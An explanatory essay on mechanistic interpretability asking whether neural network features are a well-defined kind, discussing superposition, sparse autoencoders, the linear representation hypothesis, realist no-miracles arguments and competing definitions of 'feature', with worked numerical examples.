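# Are neural network features a well-defined kind of thing?

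## What "feature" refers to and what is in dispute

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Engineers decide how the network learns from data, but they do not write the rules it ends up following, which are spread across a very large number of numerical weights. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a network computes its output by studying these weights and the numbers passed between layers. Much of this work breaks the numbers passed between layers into "features", such as one for text in Arabic or one for the colour blue. Researchers disagree about what a feature is and whether a network has one correct set of them. This matters in practice because one proposal for showing that a model is safe is to list all its features and check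 each one.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah (2022) compared understanding a neural network to reverse engineering a compiled computer program. The weights are the program's instructions, the intermediate numbers are its memory, and the features are its variables. An engineer who has only the memory must find where each variable starts and stops before working out what it stands for. A program's variables were usually put there by a human author, but nobody put any into a trained network, so it is an open question whether the network's memory divides up in the same way.

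### Activations, directions and neurons

An activation is the list of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one position in the input (roughly, one word). For a layer with two neurons, it might be (3, 1), a point on a plane. A direction is a line in that space along which something of interest may vary. To find how far the activation extends along the direction (0.6, 0.8), one multiplies the matching entries and adds the results: 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. If this number is high whenever the text is French and near zero otherwise, the direction carries information about French, even if neither neuron does so alone.

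A single neuron is a direction along one axis, and the easiest network to interpret would have one neuron for each feature. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a neuron that is strongly active at the word "blue", stays near zero elsewhere, and shifts the output towards or away from blue things when a researcher changes its value. Many neurons are not like this. A polysemantic neuron, for example, responds to unrelated things, such as pictures of cats and pictures of cars (Bereska and Gavves, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, 2024). The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites an experiment in which one language model, GPT-4, wrote short explanations of the 307,000 neurons in another, GPT-2. Only 5,203 of the explanations (under 2 per cent) captured more than half of the variance in a neuron's activity. This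 is good evidence that short descriptions of single neurons mostly fail, but weaker evidence of polysemanticity, because a neuron with one meaning that is hard to put into words would also score badly.

Polysemantic neurons can result from the choice of axes alone. Suppose two features lie along the axes of a plane, with one neuron per axis. If both feature directions rotate together by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, but the directions remain at right angles and no information is lost. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to distinguish polysemanticity, which depends on the coordinate system, from superposition, which does not.

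### Superposition and the linear representation hypothesis

Superposition is the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions, as overlapping directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied it in *Toy Models of Superposition*, using networks small enough to examine completely. The smallest example, which Shi and colleagues work through, has one neuron and two yes-or-no properties, A and B. The neuron's value is A minus B, so it is 1 when only A is present, −1 when only B is present, and 0 when neither or both are. A decoder that treats positive values as A and negative values as B therefore makes a mistake only when both are present. Such mistakes are rare when the properties are rare. If each property occurs independently in 1 per cent of inputs, both occur in about one input in 10,000, and the decoder accounts for about 99 per cent of the variance in each.

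A weaker decoder recovers less from the same neuron. The best linear readout, which can only rescale the neuron's value and add a constant, accounts for half of the variance in each property, however rare the properties are. Under a strict standard of recovery, the neuron therefore has two recoverable features or none, depending on which decoders one allows. Larger spaces have far more room for superposition because, as Bereska and Gavves note, the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. That large language models use this room is still a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons do not establish it, because such neurons also appear in networks with enough neurons to give every feature its own.

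Behind superposition lies a more basic assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, according to which features are directions. An activation x is then approximately a sum, x ≈ a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + …, in which each w is a fixed direction and each a is the strength of one feature on the current input. Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, separates two versions:

- **Weak form:** networks represent some or many of the features they use as directions.
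- **Strong form:** networks represent all, or the vast majority, of the features they use as directions.

Smith, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, considers the weak form well supported and the strong form speculative. Finding many directions that behave like features does not show how much of the computation takes some other form, and a method that can only return directions will not find the rest. Barez and colleagues similarly consider the hypothesis a useful approximation in some settings, with known counterexamples in others. The hypothesis also combines two claims that Garg, Kleinberg and Peng separate in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*: that features enter the activation linearly, and that a linear readout can recover them. In the neuron that holds A minus B, the features enter linearly but a linear readout cannot recover them.

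Neither form implies that people can understand the directions. Smith gives the example of a variable that counts how often some internal procedure has run. A network could represent this variable with a direction that matches nothing in the input or output. The strong form would give us a readable catalogue of the whole model only if each direction also had a single meaning that a person could understand in isolation.

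### From neurons to sparse autoencoders

The candidate for the basic unit has changed twice. Mechanistic work began with single neurons, and Elhage and colleagues opened their paper by describing an ideal image classifier in which each neuron fires for one visual property, such as the colour red or a dog's snout. Researchers had reason to hope for this because many layers apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which gives the neuron axes a special role in the computation. But polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated properties, made this view hard to defend, and researchers turned to directions in general. A space contains infinitely many directions, and looking at activations does not reveal which ones matter. From 2023, many researchers adopted the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns a list of directions from the first network's activations.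 SAEs drew on decades of work on sparse coding in neuroscience and signal processing. Each unit of a trained SAE is called a latent, and latents became the new candidate.

An SAE takes an activation x and processes it in two steps. The encoder computes how active each latent is:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

Here W_enc is a matrix of learned weights, b_enc is a list of learned offsets, and σ is a function that sets negative values (and in some designs small ones) to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the latents that remain:

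x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction that belongs to one latent, and together the columns form the SAE's dictionary. Training adjusts all these numbers to reduce a loss with two parts:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f)

The squared term measures reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the sum of latents does not reproduce. The term S(f) penalizes the use of many latents and is commonly the sum of the entries of f. The researcher sets its weight λ. The decoder directions are usually fixed at length 1. Otherwise, training could shrink every entry of f and lengthen the directions to compensate, which would lower the penalty without making the description sparser.

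The two parts of the loss can conflict, as a small example shows. Suppose the dictionary has three directions in a plane, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), b_dec is zero, and the activation is x = (1.28, 1.54). Suppose also that the encoder's three rows are (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), with offsets −0.5, −0.5 and 0. The encoder then computes −0.76, −0.24 and 2, and σ sets the two negative numbers to zero, giving f = (0, 0, 2). The decoder returns 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), which differs from x by 0.08 and 0.06, a squared error of 0.01. A different encoder could have used the other two latents, with f = (1.28, 1.54, 0), and reproduced x exactly.

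| Description of x | Active latents | Squared error | Loss at λ = 0.1 | Loss at λ = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f = (0, 0, 2) | 1 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.020 |
| f = (1.28, 1.54, 0) | 2 | 0 | 0.282 | 0.014 |

For the same activation, the single latent has the lower loss under the heavier penalty, and the pair has the lower loss under the lighter one.

Real SAEs are much larger. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained eight of them on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with widths (numbers of latents) from 768 to 98,304. The average number of latents active at a time, known as L0, ranged from 35 to 44. A latent is a unit of the SAE and may or may not correspond to a feature of the network. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) illustrates this with sentiment. A latent might predict a text's sentiment,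 let a researcher steer it, or be what the model relies on to judge it, and each of these claims needs its own test.

### What a well-defined kind would require

Three tests serve here to judge whether features are a well-defined kind of thing.

- **Sameness:** there is a rule for when two features are the same feature.
- **Count:** there is a definite answer to how many features a given network has, even if nobody can yet work it out.
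- **Independence:** the answers to these questions do not depend on the describer's choices.

Chemical elements pass all three. Two atoms belong to the same element if they have the same number of protons, there are 92 elements from hydrogen to uranium, and neither fact depends on chemists' interests. Constellations pass only two, because astronomers recognize exactly 88 with fixed boundaries but set those boundaries by agreement. The stars exist regardless of that agreement. Features could be similar, in that the directions might exist in the network while researchers decide how to group them into units.

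It is hard to say when two features are the same. Smith asks whether "dog" and "greyhound" would be two features or variations of one. In practice, researchers use a working rule. Leask and colleagues treated latents from two SAEs as counterparts if the cosine similarity of their directions (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) exceeded a threshold, which they set by exploratory analysis at 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma 2 2B. This is reasonable for sorting latents, but because the threshold differs between models, it does not yet define what makes two features the same.

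Smith uses coloured shapes to show why features are hard to count, as do Leask and colleagues. A network that handles three colours and three shapes could have six features, one for each colour and each shape, or nine, one for each combination such as "blue square". Either list describes every image. Each image activates two features from the list of six but only one from the list of nine, so a penalty on the number of active features favours nine, although six seems the more natural answer.

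The table above shows that the better description of an activation can change with λ, which the researcher chooses. Under the independence test, this dependence counts against features only if no setting is better than the others at showing what the network uses. Similarly, cells exist regardless of magnification, even though a microscope shows different things at different magnifications.

The strongest version of the view that features are well defined is that networks have canonical units. Leask and colleagues define these as units that are unique (no other set would do as well), complete (nothing necessary is missing) and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). A trivial relabelling, such as listing the same directions in another order, does not count as a different set. Canonical units would pass all three tests for being well defined, but features could pass without being canonical.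 They could have clear identities and a definite number and still cover only part of what a network computes, which would fit the weak form of the linear representation hypothesis. Evidence against canonical units, including evidence on whether SAEs find them, therefore does not by itself refute every realist view.

### Three sceptical claims

Doubts about features often appear together, but they amount to three claims that deny different things and would need different answers.

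**The word is ambiguous.** "Feature" can mean something in the input, such as the presence of a dog, or the item inside the network that represents it. Philosophers call these the content and the vehicle of a representation. Smith calls a direction an "atom" and reserves "feature" for what the direction represents. Definitions also conflict over whether a person must be able to understand a feature. Barez and colleagues tie the term to human-interpretable concepts, while Bereska and Gavves want a definition that includes representations alien to us. If ambiguity were the only problem, careful definition would resolve it, and one of the resulting senses might pass all three tests.

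**Networks lack such units.** This is a claim about networks, so no definition can settle it. Someone can accept that "feature" has a clear meaning and still deny that much of a network's computation fits it. For example, a program may play legal chess without any internal component that represents the rule that knights move in an L, because the rule holds only as a pattern in the whole system's behaviour. The claim comes in degrees. The weak form of the linear representation hypothesis can be true even if a good deal of the computation lacks such units, but the strong form cannot. Experiments provide direct evidence by measuring how much of a model's behaviour its supposed features account for.

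**The units exist only relative to a purpose.** On this view, a network can be divided into different units for different purposes, and nothing in the network makes one division better than the rest. Leask and colleagues come close to this view when they call the choice of dictionary size subjective and advise researchers to fit it to the task, although they remain uncertain whether canonical units exist. The view is less sceptical than the previous one, since units that are relative to a purpose can still support correct predictions and successful interventions. We would expect a coarse dictionary to suit one task and a fine dictionary another even if one of them matched the network's own variables, so that difference alone does not establish the view. A relativist also has to show that no fact about the network favours either dictionary independently of the purposes it serves.

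## The case that features are real units inside the network

Realists about features believe that facts about the network make one way of dividing it better than others. They think training produces the features and researchers discover them. Bereska and Gavves compare features to the cells of an organism and define them as the fundamental units of a network's representations, units that do not break down into simpler independent factors. They write that SAEs aim to find the "true, disentangled features" behind a network's activations. They also call these "ground truth" features, a machine-learning term for the correct answers used to score a method. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) ask how best to carve a network "at its joints". The phrase goes back to Plato, who compared good classification to a butcher cutting where the animal's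 body already divides.

If features are real in this sense, a convenient decomposition can still be wrong. An SAE might return directions that people find easy to label but that the network does not use. A realist would count this as a failure.

### Features as the variables of a program

Olah compares a network to a compiled program to explain how anyone could understand such a complicated function. The space of possible inputs grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, so nobody can understand a network by going through what it does on each input. Programmers face the same problem with software, but they can read the code, which describes the program's behaviour on all inputs and is far shorter than a list of cases. A network's weights are also a finite description, although a large model has hundreds of billions of them.

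But a reader learns little from an instruction such as y = x + 5 without knowing what x and y stand for, which depends on how the rest of the program uses them. Similarly, a weight describes how one quantity affects another, so it means little until we know what the quantities are. Olah therefore suggests that finding the variables is the central task of the field.

Olah also wants to exclude arbitrary divisions. Some researchers count any function of the input as a feature, which makes a "car and cat detector" as good a feature as a car detector. Olah thinks the difference between them is important, because the car detector seems to match a real variable behind the images and the other seems to be a mixture. He suggests two definitions that might capture this difference. Features could be the "independent units" into which a representation decomposes, or the things that would ideally each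 have their own neuron if the network had enough neurons. Neither definition requires that a person understand the feature.

The analogy explains why interpretability researchers need features, but it isn't evidence that networks have them. Olah himself introduces independent features as an assumption. The comparison to software also helps realists less than it first appears to. A compiler can reuse one memory location for several variables and remove others entirely, so different source programs can produce the same binary. A reverse engineer may therefore recover a program that works identically to the original but divides memory into different variables. A trained network has no source code that could show which division is right.

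Better evidence comes from a case in which researchers found variables they had not expected. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, that learned modular addition (addition that wraps around, like the hours on a clock). The network used a method based on Fourier transforms, roughly turning each number into an angle and combining the angles, whereas a person might add the numbers and carry. Researchers understood this only in retrospect and had not chosen these variables themselves, as one would expect if training had put the variables there. But this was one small network on one narrow task, and the variables in large language models may be less clear-cut.

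### What the toy networks showed

Realists have a more direct argument from superposition. Suppose the training data contain many rare properties, and a network predicts better if it gives each one its own direction. Training would then leave those directions in the weights, whether or not anyone later looked for them. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues built small networks to test whether training does this.

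Each input was a list of n numbers, which the paper calls features and which stand for properties such as a floppy ear in an image. Each number was zero with probability S and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The network compressed the list into m numbers, fewer than n, and then tried to rebuild it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction the network assigns to one property, b is a list of learned offsets, and ReLU is a function that sets negative numbers to zero. Training reduced the squared error on each property, weighted by an importance the researchers had chosen. For comparison, they trained a linear version without the ReLU.

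With five properties and two dimensions, the result depended on how often the properties occurred. When all five were always present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When the properties were rare, it stored more of them by letting their directions overlap. For five equally important properties, each present in 5 per cent of inputs, the directions pointed to the corners of a regular pentagon. If the directions have length 1, a property at full strength adds a false reading of about 0.31 to each of its two neighbours and −0.81 to each of the other two. The ReLU removes the negative readings, and a slightly negative offset reduces the positive ones. The linear version, which has no ReLU, never stored more properties than it had dimensions.

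A calculation with two equally important properties and one dimension shows how rare properties must be for superposition to reduce error. Let p be the probability that each property is present. If the network stores only the first property and always outputs the average value for the second, its expected error is p/3 − p²/4. If it stores the two as opposites, as in the neuron that holds A minus B, its expected error is p²/3.

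| How often each property is present | Error if the network stores one | Error if it stores both as opposites |
|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 50 per cent | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 10 per cent | 0.031 | 0.003 |

Storing both is better once p falls below 4/7, or about 57 per cent. Elhage and colleagues compared calculations like this with trained networks, varying how rare the properties were and how important the second one was. They trained ten networks at each setting, discarded the worst and averaged the rest. The networks switched abruptly from one arrangement to another, as in the theory. They concluded that superposition was the "ground truth" in these networks, and more than a useful way to describe them after the fact.

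This conclusion is reasonable for the toy networks. The researchers wrote the list of properties, but they did not decide which properties got directions, and sometimes none did. In one experiment, they used 400 equally important properties and 30 dimensions. When every property was always present, nothing favoured the listed properties, and the network used arbitrary directions instead. So whether a network stored the listed properties was a fact about the network that the researchers could have got wrong.

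The conclusion is much harder to extend to language models. Elhage and colleagues had to invent their properties because, as they acknowledge, nobody has a ground truth for features. They built the inputs from a list of these properties, and both the ReLU and the training loss treated each property separately. A language model is trained to predict the next word, without any such list. The experiments show that sparse properties lead to superposition when a network has to recover each of them. A realist about language models has to infer in the opposite direction, from activations that have a sparse description to separate properties that produced them. Other processes might also produce such activations, and the toy experiments cannot rule them out.

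The paper says it is "very unclear" what to generalize to real networks, but it offers the hypothesis that ordinary networks noisily simulate much larger ones in which every feature has its own neuron. If this is right, Olah's second definition refers to something definite, the neurons of the larger network. But it gives a single list of features only if all sufficiently large networks would develop the same neurons.

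### The no-miracles argument

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend realism without assuming that anyone already knows what all the features are. Their Explanatory View Hypothesis is that neural networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract and understand. The ideal explanation, which they call the "ur-explanation", accounts for what a network does on some range of inputs in terms of the structure it learned.

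A researcher's explanation is "explanatorily faithful" to the extent that it matches the ur-explanation. In practice, the intermediate activations it predicts should closely match the network's own at every layer. Matching only the outputs is not enough, since a different algorithm could produce the same outputs. Features are the variables of the computation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare features to subatomic particles, which physicists posit to explain what they can observe. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not require features to be directions.

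To argue that features are real, they adapt the no-miracles argument from the philosophy of science. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. For example, satellite navigation relies on predictions from the theory of relativity, and its accuracy is a reason to believe the theory. Putnam's followers draw a second conclusion, that the things named in successful theories, such as electrons, exist. The version for neural networks goes as follows:

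1. Well-trained networks make accurate predictions about inputs that they have never seen.
2. This would be a miracle if their representations and computations did not correspond, at least approximately, to things and regularities in the world.
3. An explanation of the success that needs no miracle is better than one that does.
4. Therefore, we have reason to believe that these networks contain representations of real things and approximate theories of how those things behave.

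Someone could accept all this and still doubt that researchers have described the contents correctly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi reply by using the argument a second time, with the researcher's explanation in place of the network:

1. Suppose that an explanation predicts a network's activations very well at each layer, and that these activations behave as representations when researchers intervene on them.
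2. It would be a miracle if explanations that did this were routinely far from the ur-explanation.
3. Therefore, we have reason to believe that such an explanation is approximately correct.

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding's test for representations has three conditions. The activations must carry information about a property, the network must use that information, and an intervention must be able to make the network mistake an input for one that has the property. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that "we ought to be realists about features, as variables of computation", and add that the ur-explanation is unique.

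### What a network's success can support

The first premise is secure, and the second is plausible if it means that a successful network tracks some regularity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that networks trained on randomized data may memorize it but never learn to generalize, so success on new inputs indicates that a network has found structure in the data. They also accept that some of what a network learns may be memorized answers or faulty rules of thumb.

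We can't tell from a network's success which regularity it found. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identify elephants by the texture of their hide rather than their shape, and fish by the fingers of the people holding them. A model that relies on fingers can do well on ordinary photographs of anglers, and its internal variable does correspond to something in the world, but a researcher who labelled that variable "fish" would be wrong.

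A larger problem is how to get from structure to particular units. Suppose a network stores the strength of "car" as c and the strength of "cat" as k. A researcher could also describe the same network with the variables s = c + k and d = c − k, replacing c with (s + d)/2 and k with (s − d)/2. Both descriptions predict the same activations and outputs, so the success of one is no more miraculous than the success of the other. The argument supports the claim that the network stores information about cars and cats, but it does not favour Olah's car detector over his car-and-cat detector, and a realist about features wants the network to determine which is right.

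The claim of uniqueness has the same difficulty. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe a "straightforward explanation", a full record of the arithmetic that a network performs on an input. This record matches the activations at every layer perfectly without mentioning features. They reasonably reject it as a good explanation because it is neither concise nor illuminating, but this means they are choosing the units for conciseness rather than predictive success. To show that the ur-explanation is unique, they would have to show that one concise explanation is better than all its rivals, and none of the premises above compares rivals.

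Some philosophers think a theory's success is stronger evidence for the structure it describes than for the things it names. They cite nineteenth-century physicists, who successfully predicted the behaviour of light by treating it as a wave in a material called the aether. There is no aether, but many of the theory's equations survived in its successors. Someone who took this view of neural networks would believe in the structure of their activations and suspend judgement about features.

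The second use of the argument also depends on how often wrong explanations pass the tests. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 candidate explanations are right and all of them pass, along with a tenth of the 990 wrong ones. Then 109 explanations pass, of which 99 are wrong, so an explanation that passes has about a 9 per cent chance of being right. Putnam's argument has faced the same objection, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite a formal version of that argument that avoids the error. However, they do not estimate how often wrong explanations of networks pass, and they concede that the statistical tests in use may be much too weak. Their example of an explanation that meets their standard is the one for modular addition. They say that other explanations fit less well layer by layer and noticeably change a model's performance when researchers substitute them for part of its computation.

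Ayonrinde and Jaburi partly answer the worry about rival descriptions by accepting that the best explanation for a person depends on that person's concepts and goals. They quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob, who holds that one can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision. They also point out that anyone who uses an SAE has already assumed that features are sparse and linear. These points are compatible with a single ur-explanation that different researchers approximate in different ways, just as maps at different scales can show the same coastline.

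The reply does not help with the cars and cats example, because the two descriptions there are equally precise. To choose between them, a realist needs evidence about how the network uses the information. For example, if a later nonlinear step acts on c alone, that step is more complicated to describe in terms of s and d, which is a reason from within the network to prefer c.

### Realist positions in 2025 and 2026

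Ayonrinde and Jaburi's paper, from May 2025, is unusual in defending realism so explicitly. That January, Sharkey and colleagues, a group of 29 researchers from AI companies, universities and non-profit groups, had published a review of the field. They kept the aim of carving networks at their joints but were less confident that features are where the joints lie. They list the lack of clarity about what features are among the field's most significant open questions, and they consider it unclear whether the superposition hypothesis is "fundamentally valid or merely pragmatically useful". If it is merely useful, they write, there may be better methods than sparse dictionaries for finding the joints. One can therefore be a realist about the structure of a network while doubting that it consists of sparse directions.

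Part of Sharkey and colleagues' doubt comes from an experiment on how chat models refuse harmful requests. SAEs trained on general text mostly lacked good latents for refusal, while SAEs trained on text in a chat format had them. Sharkey and colleagues call this dependence on the training data undesirable in a method that many had hoped would find a network's fundamental units of computation. A realist can answer that general text contains few refusals, so an SAE trained on it may miss a feature that is real. The finding is therefore stronger evidence against treating one SAE's dictionary as a complete list of features than against the existence of a feature for refusal.

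Other researchers continued to work within the superposition picture. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) studied apparent connections between features that arise only because the features' directions overlap. They had come to see these connections as a central obstacle to going from explaining single outputs to explaining a whole model. Calling some connections interference assumes that others are genuine, so this research still relies on a realist view of what the network computes.

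Barez and colleagues (2026) treat the linear representation hypothesis as only an approximation, which is a more modest position than Bereska and Gavves took in 2024. A realist who accepts that it is an approximation gives up the strong form of the hypothesis but can still hold that features are real wherever the approximation works.

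## The objection that "feature" has no agreed definition

A realist who claims that features exist should be able to say what would count as one. Since 2022, researchers have given about ten definitions, which conflict even on well-studied cases. Bereska and Gavves call the notion "central yet elusive" and take this as a sign that the field is still "pre-paradigmatic", meaning it has not settled on its basic concepts and methods.

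### Definitions in use

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions. They rejected the broadest, which counts any function of the input as a feature, because it lets in mixtures like Olah's car-and-cat detector. A narrower one limits features to "human understandable" concepts in the input. They doubted this too, because a network might find something that people do not yet understand. For example, AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, might rely on a chemical structure unknown to chemists. They preferred the third, which defines a feature as a property that "a sufficiently large neural network will reliably dedicate a neuron to representing". Curves qualify, because sufficiently sophisticated vision models reliably develop neurons that detect them.

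Two definitions from 2024 treat features as basic units. Bereska and Gavves define a feature as a unit of representation that "cannot be further decomposed into simpler independent factors". *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* defines features as "functions recognizing specific input properties" that form a network's "fundamental computational units". A unit could be basic in only one of these senses. For example, a network might compute with "blue square" as a single unit even though colour and shape are simpler factors.

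Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, list four objects that interpretability researchers call features: individual neurons, linear directions, elements of an SAE's dictionary, and components of circuits (the parts of a network that together produce some behaviour). They consider dictionary elements the dominant current usage. They define a feature much more broadly themselves, as "simply a subspace", such as a line or plane through the origin of activation space, and experiments have to show whether it means anything. By contrast, the post *thoughts on toy models of superposition* defines a feature as a number computed from a layer's activations that has "some qualitative meaning". Barez and colleagues (2026) require still more, defining features as geometric structures in activation space whose activation is "predictive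 of, and causally relevant to," a concept.

### One latent under ten definitions

The best-known latent comes from Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model that Anthropic released in 2024. Templeton and colleagues trained an SAE with 34 million latents on one of the model's middle layers. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes the latent as active mainly on text about the Golden Gate Bridge and pictures of it. Other bridges can also activate it. When researchers amplified the latent, the model's output began to mention the Golden Gate Bridge constantly.

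| A feature is … | Is this latent one? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| a property that people can understand | Yes | People understand what it is for a text to mention the bridge |
| a property to which a large enough network gives a neuron | Unknown | Nobody has trained the larger network |
| a unit without simpler independent parts | Unknown | A wider dictionary might split it |
| a fundamental unit of computation | Unknown | Amplifying it changes the output, but the network may normally compute with other units |
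| a neuron | No | It is a direction in a layer where single neurons have no special role |
| a direction | Yes | Every latent has a decoder direction |
| an element of a dictionary | Yes | It belongs to the SAE's dictionary |
| a component of a circuit | Depends on the behaviour | It might contribute to an answer about San Francisco and play no part in arithmetic |
| a subspace | Yes | Its direction is a line, and every line through the origin is a subspace |
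| a structure that predicts and affects a concept | Yes, roughly | It is active mainly when the bridge comes up, and amplifying it changes what the model talks about |

Some of these positive answers carry very little information, because every latent in the dictionary is a direction, a dictionary element and a subspace. But according to Chalmers, just under half of the latents seemed interpretable, and Claude itself did the interpreting. The SAE therefore found either 34 million features or fewer than 17 million, depending on the definition.

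Several definitions also fail the tests for a well-defined kind. Dictionary elements have clear identities and a definite number, but only within one SAE, whose width a researcher chose. There are infinitely many subspaces. There are also infinitely many structures that predict and affect a concept, unless the definition includes a rule for choosing among them. For example, a direction five degrees away from the bridge direction has a cosine similarity of 0.996 with it and would presumably predict and steer almost as well. Barez and colleagues accept that features need not be unique. They warn that a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests may be only one of several structures associated with refusal.

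The definition based on large networks and the one based on simpler parts could both pass all three tests. The one based on fundamental units of computation might also pass if it specified what makes a unit fundamental.

### Circular definitions and missing stopping points

Elhage and colleagues admit that the definition based on large networks is "slightly circular". A network is presumably large enough when it has a neuron for every feature, so we would need to know what the features are to know whether a network is large enough. One could avoid the circle by defining a feature as a property for which every network above some size has a neuron. Whether any property meets this condition would then be a question of fact. Perhaps larger networks keep replacing general neurons with more specific ones, such as "dog" with "greyhound", so that no list of features is ever final.

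The definition also assumes that a neuron is a meaningful unit, which is not true in every layer. In some layers, a researcher could multiply the activations by an invertible matrix M and compensate by applying M⁻¹ to the weights that take them as input, and the model would produce the same outputs with different neurons. The definition therefore works only if the imagined large network treats its neurons separately, for example by applying a nonlinear function to each.

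Defining features as components of circuits is similarly circular. Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a graph whose nodes can be features or computational components such as layers, so we would need another way to recognize features before we could use circuits to find them.

The definition based on simpler parts needs a test for whether something has them. Bereska and Gavves build on one from Engels and colleagues, who call a feature reducible if it separates into independent patterns that occur together, or if it is a mixture of patterns that never occur together. Suppose that a third of the shapes in a dataset are blue, a third are square, and colour and shape are independent. Then a ninth of the shapes are blue squares, and "blue square" is reducible. But if nine in ten blue shapes were square, blue squares would make up 30 per cent of the data instead of 11, and the test would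 not separate colour from shape because they would no longer be independent. Whether a feature is reducible therefore depends on the data. This is compatible with realism, since a researcher does not choose the data on which someone else trained a network.

Where the splitting should stop is less clear. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) describe a "scientist" latent that splits in wider SAEs into latents for Einstein, Turing and the physicist Maria Goeppert-Mayer. Passages about Einstein rarely discuss Turing, so "scientist" looks like a mixture. By the same reasoning, "Einstein" could split into his physics and his politics, and eventually into single memorized passages. Greenspan and colleagues conjecture that a trained network has learned structure only down to some level of detail. If so, splitting beyond that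 level would be a mistake, and a realist would have a stopping point that no researcher chose. However, they do not expect a network to have only one natural scale.

### Definitions that depend on people

A definition that requires people to understand a feature clearly fails the independence test, because the list of features can then change while the network stays the same. For example, AlphaFold's hypothetical chemical structure would become a feature on the day a chemist understood it.

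Bereska and Gavves have another reason to define features without reference to people. Changes to an image that are too small for a person to notice can make a network misclassify it. Some researchers suggest this happens because the network relies on patterns that are informative but mean nothing to us. If they are right, a list of features limited to human concepts would omit patterns that determine the network's answers.

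Barez and colleagues use "feature" for representations of "a human-interpretable concept", but they define a concept as a reusable unit of information that "need not admit a natural human description". The wider reading fits their formal definition better. As they acknowledge, the narrower one fits what researchers mostly study. It also has a practical basis, since an explanation in terms that nobody understands is not much use. But this is a reason to look for interpretable features first, not to exclude the others from the definition.

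### Vehicles and contents

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) attribute part of the confusion to researchers using "feature" both for vehicles, such as neurons and directions, and for contents, such as curves and positive sentiment. Williams had pointed out this ambiguity the year before. The written word "cat", for example, is a vehicle made of three letters, and its content is the animal. In a network, vehicles act on one another to produce the output, and their contents explain why this leads to sensible behaviour.

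Many of the definitions are about different things once we separate vehicles from contents. Elhage and colleagues were defining contents, while the neurons, directions and dictionary elements listed by Joshi and colleagues are vehicles. Barez and colleagues use "feature" for the vehicle and "concept" for the content. Bereska and Gavves define a unit inside the network, but they build on a test for independent patterns in the input. Such a unit can fail to match an independent pattern. For example, a network could store "blue square" along a single direction, in which case the content would have two simpler parts but the vehicle would have none.

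The distinction dissolves several disputes:

- **Whether features are in the input or in the network.** The property is in the input and its vehicle is in the network.
- **Whether features are linear.** Elhage and colleagues write that features are "almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input", and that only the step from features to activations is linear. Recognizing a dog from pixels is a nonlinear task, but the network can still record the result along a fixed direction.
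- **Whether a neuron that holds A minus B has one feature or two.** It is one neuron that carries two contents.

It does not tell us which content a vehicle has. Williams and colleagues ask what makes a representation stand for cats rather than dogs or "cat-shaped things". The answer might depend on the inputs that activate it, the outputs it leads to, the examples in training, or its relations to other vehicles. For the Golden Gate latent, the inputs and outputs suggest different contents. Other bridges can activate it, which suggests a broader content, but amplifying it made the model talk about the Golden Gate Bridge in particular. More experiments would describe both patterns in greater detail, but to decide which one matters we would need a theory of content, and philosophers have several competing ones.

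The distinction also leaves open how to divide a network into vehicles. In the earlier example of cars and cats, the two variables could be vehicles, but so could their sum and difference. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has only one correct decomposition, so they do not offer the distinction as a way to find it.

### Concepts, propositions and attitudes

Even if researchers used "feature" only for contents, the word would cover very different kinds of content. Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, distinguishes concepts, such as *Golden Gate Bridge*, from propositions, such as *the Golden Gate Bridge is large*, which can be true or false. The concepts *kill* and *humans* might both be active because the system represents that it should kill humans, or because it represents that it should not. Chalmers also distinguishes a proposition from the attitude a system takes to it. A system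 that represents the outbreak of a war might believe that it has happened or have it as a goal.

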